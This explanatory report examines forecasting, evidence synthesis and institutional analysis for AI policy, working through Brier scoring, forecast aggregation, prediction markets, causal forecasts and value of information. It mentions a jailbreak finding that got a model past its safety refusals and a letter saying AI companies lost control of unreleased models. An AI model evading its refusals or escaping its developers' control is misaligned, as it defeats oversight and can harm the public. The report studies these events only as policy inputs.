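# Epistemic infrastructure for AI policy: forecasting, evidence synthesis and analysis, and whether they change decisions

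## The decisions governments face about AI and the tools meant to inform them

Epistemic infrastructure is the standing institutions, platforms and data that a society uses to find out what is true and what is likely. National statistics offices and weather services are old examples. The infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) is newer and has more gaps. It includes websites where people forecast AI progress, institutes that test new models, databases of AI accidents, panels of scientists who review the research, and think tanks that work out how a proposed law would operate. The people who build these things hope they will help officials, legislators and voters make better decisions. That depends both on whether the information is good and on whether anyone decides differently because of it.

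Governments have had to act on AI while experts disagree widely about where it is heading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, compared estimates of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s, while the large expert survey cited in the review gave 2047 for a similar milestone. People with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reached very different conclusions.

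### Four decisions of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off worldwide. The Department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. Five senators complained about the episode in a letter included in the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The Department had first cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a "narrow jailbreak finding", a way of getting a model past its safety refusals. The senators allowed that the concern might have been real, but objected that nobody outside could see the standard being applied.

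*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would turn this kind of intervention into a standing power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, and the FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). To apply that test, an official would need to know what the model can do that models already available cannot, and how likely serious harm is in the coming months if the model stays available. The official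 would also need to know how much a block would reduce that risk, given that rivals may soon release something similar, and what the model's users would lose.

Governments also have to decide which safeguards companies must have in place, whether or not anyone blocks a model. In early December the White House and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed that the companies would have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A legislator deciding whether to make such safeguards compulsory would want to know whether audits catch the failures that matter and whether the controls reduce incidents, but that evidence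 won't be available by the end of January.

The third decision is whether to prepare for job losses that may not come. In October, Senate Democrats released a draft bill that would extend unemployment benefits in downturns and pay workers displaced by AI while they retrain, as summarised in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). According to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26, and widespread AI-driven unemployment has not yet appeared. The 8.5% threshold is a trigger, meaning a measurable condition set in advance that starts an agreed action. Officials need only the published unemployment rate to apply it. The retraining payments are harder to run because someone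 has to establish that a particular worker lost their job because of AI, and not because of a recession or bad management.

Legislators deciding whether to pass a bill to help workers displaced by AI would like to know how many jobs will be lost, when, and in which occupations, but they may not need to wait for those answers. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, from the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of the losses doesn't justify withholding help that workers could use today. If so, a better forecast of job losses would affect the bill's budget more than the decision to pass it, which would make the forecast less useful to legislators (economists call this usefulness the value of information).

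The last of the four decisions is whether to limit the use of AI to build better AI. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. A more modest bill, described by the Office of Congressman Whitesides, would direct CAISI to monitor how far AI systems autonomously develop their successors. The most important information for this decision is how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and that information is held inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to track it but may be reluctant to share it because they fear how competitors and regulators would use it.

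### Five families of tools

**Forecasts by people** are judgements about future events, ideally expressed as probabilities. Researchers survey experts, platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from anyone willing to make them, and firms recruit superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding scores in past tournaments. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Most of these methods combine many opinions into one forecast. Some forecasters instead build models that project trends in chips, investment and computing power. Philanthropic funders, AI companies, researchers and journalists regularly read forecasts about AI. Officials read them too, though Sarma and colleagues judge that decision-makers have historically underused them.

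**Forecasts by AI** come from software built around a language model. Typically, the program searches for recent news on a question, gives the results to the model, prompts it for a probability, and repeats the process several times to average out the noise. Start-ups, university groups and AI companies build these systems, and their users so far are mostly forecasting platforms, investors and researchers. The attraction for government is that a program can forecast many more questions than a panel of people, which may take weeks over a few dozen. A program can also redo the work for each of forty variants of a draft regulation, which few panels would agree to do.

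**Measurements and incident records** cover what AI systems can do now and what has already gone wrong. The most common measurement tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems. Non-profit groups such as METR and Epoch AI measure capabilities, as do AI companies and two government bodies, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Governments can also use measurements to decide which companies a rule covers. Tom's Hardware reports that a presidential order of June 2026 asks companies for up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models, and that the National Security Agency and two other agencies are to build a classified benchmark to determine which models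 qualify. Benchmarks become less informative over time, however. Sarma and colleagues note that systems often reach the top of the scale on leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions leak into training data.

Incident records, by contrast, depend on someone noticing a failure and being willing to report it. Volunteers and researchers compile public databases largely from press coverage, and regulators collect reports where the law requires companies to file them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained in a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026) that AI companies had been less than open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. The signatories were campaigning for binding rules, so they had a reason to put the complaint strongly. Even so, incident counts are hard to interpret, because a rise can reflect more failures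 or only more reporting.

**Evidence synthesis** is a structured review that finds, weighs and combines the research on a question. Academic panels, national academies and research organisations write these reviews, mostly for ministers and civil servants who have no time to read the studies. The most prominent one on AI is the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The RAND review is smaller, and unusual because language models drafted most of its text while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Governments also commission reports from their own people. The White House's AI task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Whether that report counts as evidence synthesis will depend on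 how its writers search for and weigh the research, and on whether they had settled the conclusion beforehand.

**Institutional analysis** is the study of which bodies hold which powers and incentives, and of how a policy would work through them. Think tanks, law institutes and advocacy groups produce it, and legislators' staff are its keenest users. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies on AI and work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the economist Robert Litan, goes into more detail and works out the costs of a scheme to insure workers against disruption. The use of such analysis is sometimes visible. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act spent seven weeks in 2026 reworking an earlier draft after outside comments, narrowing the clause overriding state laws and sharpening the auditing rules.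 *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, collects praise for the result from the Institute for Law & AI, a Carnegie Endowment fellow and others. Outside comments evidently changed the bill, but a sponsor's collection of praise is weak evidence about which comment changed which clause.

### Scoring a forecast

Of the five families, forecasts are the easiest to mark right or wrong, provided forecasters state them properly. A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a set date. "AI will probably disrupt the labour market soon" is not one, because it gives no numerical chance, defined event or date to check it against.

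Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event happened. "Will the official US unemployment rate reach 8.5% in any month before January 2029?" is nearly precise enough to resolve as written, though a careful writer would still specify which published series counts and how to treat later revisions. "Will AI cause mass unemployment?" cannot be resolved until someone defines both "mass" and "cause". Wording can shift forecasts by decades. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median expert date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Making a question more precise can also make it less informative about AI, since unemployment could reach 8.5% because of a banking crisis and the question would still resolve "yes".

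Calibration is the match between stated chances and outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to ten unrelated events will quite often see only five of them happen, or as many as nine. This is difficult in AI policy because few forecasts have resolved, a shortage that Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts about the 2040s will not resolve for years.

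The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an event 80%. If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and scorers average over many questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, so an average above that is worse than a shrug. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers, and some published track records still use it.)

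Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance, and says so, expects an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 100% to look decisive or 60% to look prudent worsens the expected score to 0.20.

Unlike calibration, the score also reflects how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. If 20 of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 20% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, but hasn't separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. A second forecaster gives 80% to 20 of the questions, of which 16 turn out "yes", and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better (lower) score of 0.07.

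Brier scores depend on how hard the questions were, so comparing forecasters is fair only if they answered the same ones. The scores also barely reflect disagreements about rare disasters. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, their scores on that question differ by about 0.0001, although a tenfold difference in risk might well decide whether a regulator blocks a model.

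### From a question to a changed decision

An accurate forecast can still be useless to a government. For any of these tools to alter a decision, five things have to happen:

1. Someone asks a question that bears on the decision.
2. The answer is accurate.
3. The answer reaches the person who decides, while there is still time.
4. That person believes it.
5. The decision changes.

Success at one link is not evidence of success at the next. If, for illustration, each link held 80% of the time when the earlier ones had held, all five would hold in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A researcher who studied any single link would still find that it usually held.

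Forecasts often don't address the decision an official faces. Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20% chance of some event is of little use to an official who wants to know whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome if, say, a certain law passes. Even those can mislead, since legislators may pass the law because the danger has grown. The official wants a causal forecast, which estimates how much the law itself would change the chance. Causal forecasts are much harder to score because, if the law passes, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

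Scored track records measure accuracy, the second link, but they don't test the other links. Results from a classified benchmark may reach the agencies that built it but not a member of Congress who has to vote. Officials may also doubt the information they receive, sometimes with good reason. For example, they may discount a safety test that a company ran on its own product, which is partly why Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Even people who accept the same forecast can choose differently because they weigh the harms differently or because one of them has no budget. An unchanged decision is not always a failure, since good information sometimes confirms that the existing plan was right.

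The fact that information changed a decision also doesn't show that it justified the change. On 12 June, officials received a finding about a jailbreak and evidently believed it, and within hours two models were offline worldwide. Information has rarely changed a decision about AI so fast. Eight weeks later, the senators were still trying to find out whether the finding justified the order.

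## Theory: how opinions are turned into forecasts

Suppose a regulator asks three people how likely it is that a newly released AI model will help someone carry out a serious cyberattack this year, and they answer 10%, 20% and 60%. Any of them may be misstating what they believe, to look bold or to avoid blame. Scoring rules are meant to discourage this. Even if all three are honest, the regulator needs a single number, and aggregation methods and prediction markets are ways to produce one. The regulator also wants to know how much a new rule would reduce the danger, which is harder to learn from forecasters.

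### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Brier was looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put it. A few lines of algebra show that his rule rewards honesty whatever the forecaster believes, as it did in the earlier 80% example. If the forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected score is

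p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster reports p. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Shading a forecast by 30 percentage points raises the expected score by 0.09, but shading it by five points raises it by only 0.0025, so the rule does little to deter a forecaster who has some other reason to shade slightly.

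Some natural-looking scoring rules reward lying. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes rain is 70% likely and says so, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she says 100%, it rises to 0.70, so she does best by always claiming to be certain of whichever outcome she thinks more likely.

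The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is also strictly proper, but it treats rare events differently. If a catastrophe happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and anyone who said 0% gets an infinite penalty. As long as the catastrophe hasn't happened, however, the first two forecasters' logarithmic penalties differ by less than 0.01. Neyman suggests the logarithmic score for people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Metaculus uses it, while Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score.

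All of this assumes that forecasters want a good score, but they often have other goals. Organisers rarely pay forecasters in proportion to their scores outside the laboratory, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), and winner-take-all contests can encourage forecasters to take big risks. Suppose ten forecasters all think an event is 80% likely, and there is one prize for the best score on that question, with ties broken at random. If all ten report 80%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports 100% instead, that forecaster wins outright if the event happens. But if all ten report 100%, any one of them could double their chance of winning, from 10% to 20%, by switching to 0%. The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) makes a similar point about the title of superforecaster,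 since finishing in the top 2% is a different goal from being as accurate as possible.

### Three forecasts into one

The mean of three forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60% is 30%, and the median, the middle forecast, is 20%. A third method averages the odds, meaning the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 1/9, 1/4 and 3/2. Their geometric mean (multiply them and take the cube root) is about 0.35, which converts back to a probability of 26%. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, so the method is also called log-odds averaging.

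Averaging forecasts helps mainly because it cancels random error. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts from geopolitical tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency. For people without training in probability, averaging improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but about 0.02 of that gain was lost, partly because a simple average tends to be too close to 50%.

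The right average depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the plain mean is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from a situation like this, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener has no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%, a difference that matters for a catastrophic risk.

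Neyman gives an example where averaging log odds works better than averaging probabilities. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each therefore puts about 50% on each of the two beds they haven't checked. Averaging their probabilities gives the third bed only 50%, even though together they have nearly ruled out the other two. Averaging their log odds gives it about 95%. The forecasters hold different evidence about the same case, and averaging their probabilities loses some of it.

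The regulator might also trust some forecasters more than others. If it uses past accuracy to give the person who said 10% a weight of 3, the one in the middle a weight of 2, and the person who said 60% a weight of 1, the mean falls from 30% to 22%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues describe a scheme that bases weights on one minus a forecaster's average Brier score. Newcomers start at 0.75, the score anyone would get by always answering 50%. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for weighting by past accuracy. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, they found that accuracy in the previous year was the best predictor of which forecasters would do well. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) applies the same approach to AI forecasts, learning each model's weight from its past forecasts. But learning weights requires resolved questions, and there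 are few about the long-range future of AI.

A further adjustment, extremizing, pushes the aggregate away from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help. First, someone whose best estimate would be 99% can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by many, so errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards the middle. Second, each forecaster knows they are missing information and so keeps their forecast closer to 50%, although the group as a whole may be missing much less.

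The second reason depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Neyman illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Before seeing any flips, two people put the chance that tomorrow's flip lands heads at 1/2. Each then sees one flip come up heads and raises that to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 3/4, which is higher than either person's forecast.

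The usual formula turns an aggregate p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which amounts to raising the odds to the power a. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested an adjustment of this kind on forecasts from over 1,300 experts, and Neyman reports that a value of 2 did well. Applied to the regulator's 26%, it gives 11%. That assumes the three forecasters started from 50%. If they all started from a historical rate of 20%, their evidence has on average moved them up, and the same push should start from 20%. The result is then 32%. A regulator who doesn't know the starting point could cut the forecast by more than half when the evidence called for raising it.

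Extremizing can also go too far. Baron and colleagues found cases in which the best value of a was below 1, because the forecasts were already too extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes a long-held suspicion that the method's successes came from fitting the formula to past data, but tentatively accepts the method after a theoretical argument from Neyman and a co-author. AI specialists tend to read the same papers and test the same models, so their forecasts probably need less extremizing than those of people working from separate sources.

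### Crowds and policy experiments

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the economist Nicholas Otis tested whether aggregation helps predict which of two policies will work better, a question closer to the regulator's. Academics forecast the results of seven large randomised experiments before seeing them. The experiments covered cash transfers and psychotherapy in Kenya, wage subsidies in Jordan, vaccination in Sweden and several others. According to the Living Library, a website that republishes research on governance, 863 academics made 9,295 forecasts.

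For example, researchers in the Swedish experiment offered some people about $24 to get a COVID-19 vaccine and gave others information about its safety and effectiveness. The payment raised the vaccination rate by just over four percentage points. The information raised it by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Fifty-two experts had forecast both effects. Otis drew thousands of random groups from these experts, averaged the forecasts in each group, and checked whether the average ranked the payment above the information. Only 55% of single experts got the order right, compared with 95% of groups of ten and nearly all groups of 30.

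Across 161 such comparisons, individuals picked the better policy 65% of the time and crowds of 30 picked it 86% of the time. Crowds of ten experts achieved most of that gain, improving on individuals by 17 or 18 percentage points. When Otis kept only the pairs whose measured effects clearly differed, crowds of 30 were right 92% of the time.

Adding experts improves a forecast only if their average belief is right. A larger crowd's forecast tends to be closer to that average, so if the average expert had ranked the policies incorrectly, larger crowds would have been wrong more reliably. The 161 comparisons are also not independent, since many share a policy, and Otis did not adjust for that. None of the experiments dealt with AI. They tested well-defined measures on people who could be randomly assigned to them, in fields where the experts, mainly economists, had seen many similar trials.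 An expert asked about licensing AI models has no such trials to draw on. Still, 65% is a poor record for a single adviser choosing between two options, and a minister who can consult one economist can usually consult ten.

### How a market sets a price

A prediction market combines opinions through trading. If a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to make 10 cents by buying, and each purchase pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 50% likely sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles when neither buyers nor sellers see a profit worth taking, which is the argument for treating it as a probability, as journalists do.

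Markets have done reasonably well in tests. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or state probabilities in a poll, on 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls, but simple means are easy to beat because they are too close to 50%.

A market needs people on both sides of a trade. When few people trade, the price may be days old or reflect one person's opinion. One remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The economist Robin Hanson's version builds on proper scoring. Each trader replaces the current forecast with their own and is eventually paid for any improvement in the score or charged for any decline, so even a lone trader has a reason to report honestly. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds that a market of this kind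 is more accurate than one in which traders deal only with each other, especially on questions that attract little trading.

Thin markets are also easier to manipulate. Suppose an investor in AI companies wants the public to believe that human-level AI is close, and buys contracts until the price jumps. In a busy market, better-informed traders would sell at the inflated price and the investor would lose money to them, but in a thin one perhaps nobody would bother. Sarma and colleagues consider thin markets on distant events particularly vulnerable to well-funded traders who want to promote a story.

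With rare events, correcting the price may not be worth the trouble. Say a disaster has a 1% chance of happening within a year and the contract trades at 3 cents. A trader can bet against the disaster by putting up 97 cents for a 99% chance of a dollar, for an expected profit of 2 cents. A savings account at 4% would earn nearly twice that on the same money, with no risk, so the price can stay at three times the true probability. The problem is worse for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect if it happened.

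Long horizons distort prices even when the event is likely. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in five years is worth about 82 cents today. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens by then, with a 90% chance of paying, is worth about 74 cents (0.90 × 82), so a reader who treats the price as a probability is 16 points too low. The opposite bet is worth about 8 cents. If the two sides together must put up a full dollar, a trader who knows the true probability would bet against the event only when the contract's price is above about 92 cents, and has no reason to trade between 74 and 92 cents. Exchanges could fix most of this by paying interest on the money they hold. Otherwise, a price for an AI event in the 2030s gives only a rough idea of what traders believe.

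### Conditional and causal forecasts

The regulator might ask for two conditional forecasts of serious harm, one if a proposed AI safety law passes and one if it fails. Even if the forecasters and the market work perfectly and both forecasts are exactly right, comparing them can give the wrong answer about whether the law would increase or reduce harm.

Imagine that there is a 50% chance of an alarming AI incident before the vote. Legislators pass the law in 80% of the worlds with an incident and 20% of those without. An incident is also a sign of danger. After one, the chance of later harm is 20% with the law and 30% without it. If there is no incident, the chances are 5% and 10%. In 1,000 possible worlds the results would look like this:

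| | Law passes | Law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 400 worlds, 80 with harm (20%) | 100 worlds, 30 with harm (30%) |
| No incident | 100 worlds, 5 with harm (5%) | 400 worlds, 40 with harm (10%) |
| All worlds | 500 worlds, 85 with harm (17%) | 500 worlds, 70 with harm (14%) |

The law reduces harm whether or not there is an incident. But the conditional forecasts put the risk of harm higher with the law (17%) than without it (14%), because legislators mostly pass it in worlds that are already dangerous. The causal forecast compares passing the law in all 1,000 worlds with passing it in none. Harm would follow in 125 worlds with the law and 200 without it, so the law cuts the risk from 20% to 12.5%.

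A market can't price the causal forecast directly. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets can pay out only on events people can observe. A market can offer bets on harm if the law passes and refund everyone if it doesn't, but well-informed traders would price those bets at 17 cents. Otis could score causal forecasts because his experiments assigned policies at random, which breaks the link between the policy and the prior danger, but legislatures are unlikely to choose AI laws at random.

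The alternative is to ask for forecasts under more conditions. In the example, separate forecasts for worlds with and without an incident show that the law helps. Drawing on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, Alexander suggests that a causal forecast combines many such conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 branches, far too many for a panel of people but manageable for AI forecasters, whose skill at conditional questions is still uncertain. The conditions should describe the world before the vote. If a forecaster also holds fixed something that the law changes, such as how much companies spend on testing, the comparison leaves out part of the law's benefit. Even a long list of conditions may omit a factor that affected both how legislators voted and how great the danger was.

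The Institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether forecasters can predict the causal effects of decisions at all. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which lets them observe causal effects that can't be observed in real politics. Their findings about the gap between conditional and causal forecasting skill will apply to AI policy only if the gap is similar outside the game.

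### Forecasts that alter what they predict

The discussion so far assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event, but a regulator who reads the forecast may act on it. Sarma and colleagues list this feedback, which they call reflexivity, among the limitations of current AI forecasting. It can leave a forecaster with no correct number to publish. Suppose an accident has a 40% chance if the regulator does nothing and a 10% chance if it steps in, and it steps in whenever the published forecast is 25% or more. Any forecast of 25% or more is then too high, because the regulator's action lowers the chance to 10%. Any lower forecast is too low, because the regulator does nothing and the chance stays at 40%. If the regulator's response were gradual, so that the true chance was 40% minus 0.6 times the published forecast, a forecast of 25% would be correct. When the response is all or nothing, the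 forecaster does better to publish both figures, 40% without action and 10% with it.

Under the usual Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster can also score worse for giving a useful warning. If the forecaster puts the chance of an accident at 40%, the regulator steps in and no accident follows, the forecaster scores 0.16, while a rival who said 10% scores 0.01.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose investors will fund an AI project only if forecasters give it at least a 50% chance of success, and that its true chance is 70% with the money and 30% without. A published forecast of either 70% or 30% would then be correct, because the first brings in the money and the second keeps it away. Both are well calibrated, so whoever publishes the forecast is in effect choosing whether the project gets funded.

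## Theory: when information should change a decision

Suppose a government agency is deciding whether to buy a safeguard against the failure of an AI system that helps run a power grid. The safeguard costs $10 million and would avert a loss of $100 million, so it is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 10%. The agency estimates the chance at 6%, so it does not buy the safeguard and has an expected loss of $6 million.

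A forecasting service offers to study the system. The agency thinks the service will come back with either 3% (with probability 0.7) or 13% (with probability 0.3). These average out at 6%, as they should, because an agency that expected a higher average ought to have raised its own estimate already. If the forecast is 3%, the agency still does nothing and expects to lose $3 million. If it is 13%, the agency spends $10 million on the safeguard to avoid an expected loss of $13 million. Its expected cost with the service is

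0.7 × $3 million + 0.3 × $10 million = $5.1 million

The $0.9 million saving is the value of the information, and the most the agency should pay for the study. A forecaster who knew for certain whether the system would fail would save the agency only $5.4 million, because the agency would still have to buy the safeguard 6% of the time.

If a rival service will report either 5% or 7%, its forecast is worth nothing to the agency, however accurate, because both figures are below 10% and the agency would do nothing in either case. The same forecast would be worth $0.5 million to an agency whose safeguard cost $6 million, because that agency would buy the safeguard at 7% but not at 5%.

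A forecast can also come too late to be worth anything. If a quarter of the danger has passed by the time the agency receives the 13% forecast, a $10 million safeguard can avert less than $10 million of expected loss.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Standard accuracy scores don't show whether a forecast is useful for a particular decision. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a score built around a single threshold, which penalises a forecast only for falling on the wrong side of it. If the threshold is 10%, forecasts of 5% and 7% get the same score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score averages such penalties over every threshold, with equal weight on each. A forecaster can therefore earn a good Brier score by being informative at thresholds that no agency uses. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds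 near 0 and 100%, which suits agencies guarding against rare disasters, but it still averages over many thresholds rather than using the one relevant to the decision.

Changing someone's beliefs is also different from changing their decision. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to propose "cruxes", smaller questions whose answers should shift opinion on a larger one. If the larger question is whether the US will have a recession, a crux might be whether investment in AI data centres will level off within six months. Across 293 larger questions, they measured how far prices on the prediction market Polymarket moved when each crux was settled. The three strongest models, which newer ones have since replaced, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments.

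Dai and colleagues call their measure the value of information, but they define it as the expected fall in uncertainty, whether or not anyone has a decision to make. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. This measure can rank forecasters in the wrong order for a particular agency. Imagine a third service that would rule out the failure one time in three, by reporting 0%, and would otherwise report 9%.

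| Possible forecasts | Expected Brier score | Uncertainty removed | Value to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 7% | 0.0563 | 0.001 bits | Nothing |
| 0% or 9% | 0.0546 | 0.036 bits | Nothing |
| 3% or 13% | 0.0543 | 0.024 bits | $0.9 million |

Neither a 0% nor a 9% forecast would lead the agency to buy the safeguard. Yet the service that reports those forecasts removes 50% more uncertainty than the one the agency should hire, and the two services have almost the same Brier score.

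### Confidence in the source

The agency also has to trust the forecaster. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the first service's forecasts are just noise. If the service forecasts 13%, the agency should raise its own estimate only halfway from 6%, to 9.5%, which is not enough to justify the purchase. It would have to be at least 57% sure that the forecasts weren't noise before it should buy. Even if the service is excellent, the agency gains nothing from that unless it has some reason to believe it, such as a published track record.

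Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate three things people mean by confidence in an estimate: how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable analysts disagree, and how much the estimate is likely to change with further study. On the standard theory of expected costs, an agency that has to choose today should treat a 6% estimate based on years of data the same as a 6% estimate based on a hunch. If it can wait, the likely effect of further study matters a great deal. But more study doesn't always help when the evidence is poor. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of estimating the chance of a war between the US and China by 2030, which is largely speculative but probably wouldn't change much with more analysis.

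They illustrate the point with two presidential decisions. In autumn 2010 intelligence officials told Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and he asked them to find out more. By the following spring they had run out of ways to learn more. One senior official put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95% and another at 60%, and delay made it more likely that the people in the compound would notice the surveillance or leave. Obama ordered the raid. In 2007 George W. Bush's analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian site was a military reactor. Bush chose not to bomb it, partly because it was years from producing material for a weapon and there was time to learn more. These accounts rely heavily on memoirs by intelligence officials, who may have made the reasoning tidier than it was. Even so, the less certain estimate led to action, which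 makes sense if the presidents cared about what they could still learn.

### Forecasts as scenarios

This kind of calculation is hard to do for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues doubt that anyone can forecast its arrival well enough for governments to plan around a date. AGI would arrive only once and had not arrived when they wrote, so no forecaster had a record of predicting it, and skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over. The best-known models depend on quantities such as the computing power of the human brain, for which estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and few outsiders have checked the models. Experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question. Sarma and colleagues regard some signals as robust, including the growth in computing power, the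 money going into AI and the general shift towards earlier forecasts, but they rate predictions of a specific date as weak.

They argue that governments should use AGI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. American planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would do great damage and takes years to prepare for. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises of this kind at RAND. Participants face an acute national crisis that is also a sign of progress towards far more powerful AI, and work out its implications with someone playing the National Security Advisor.

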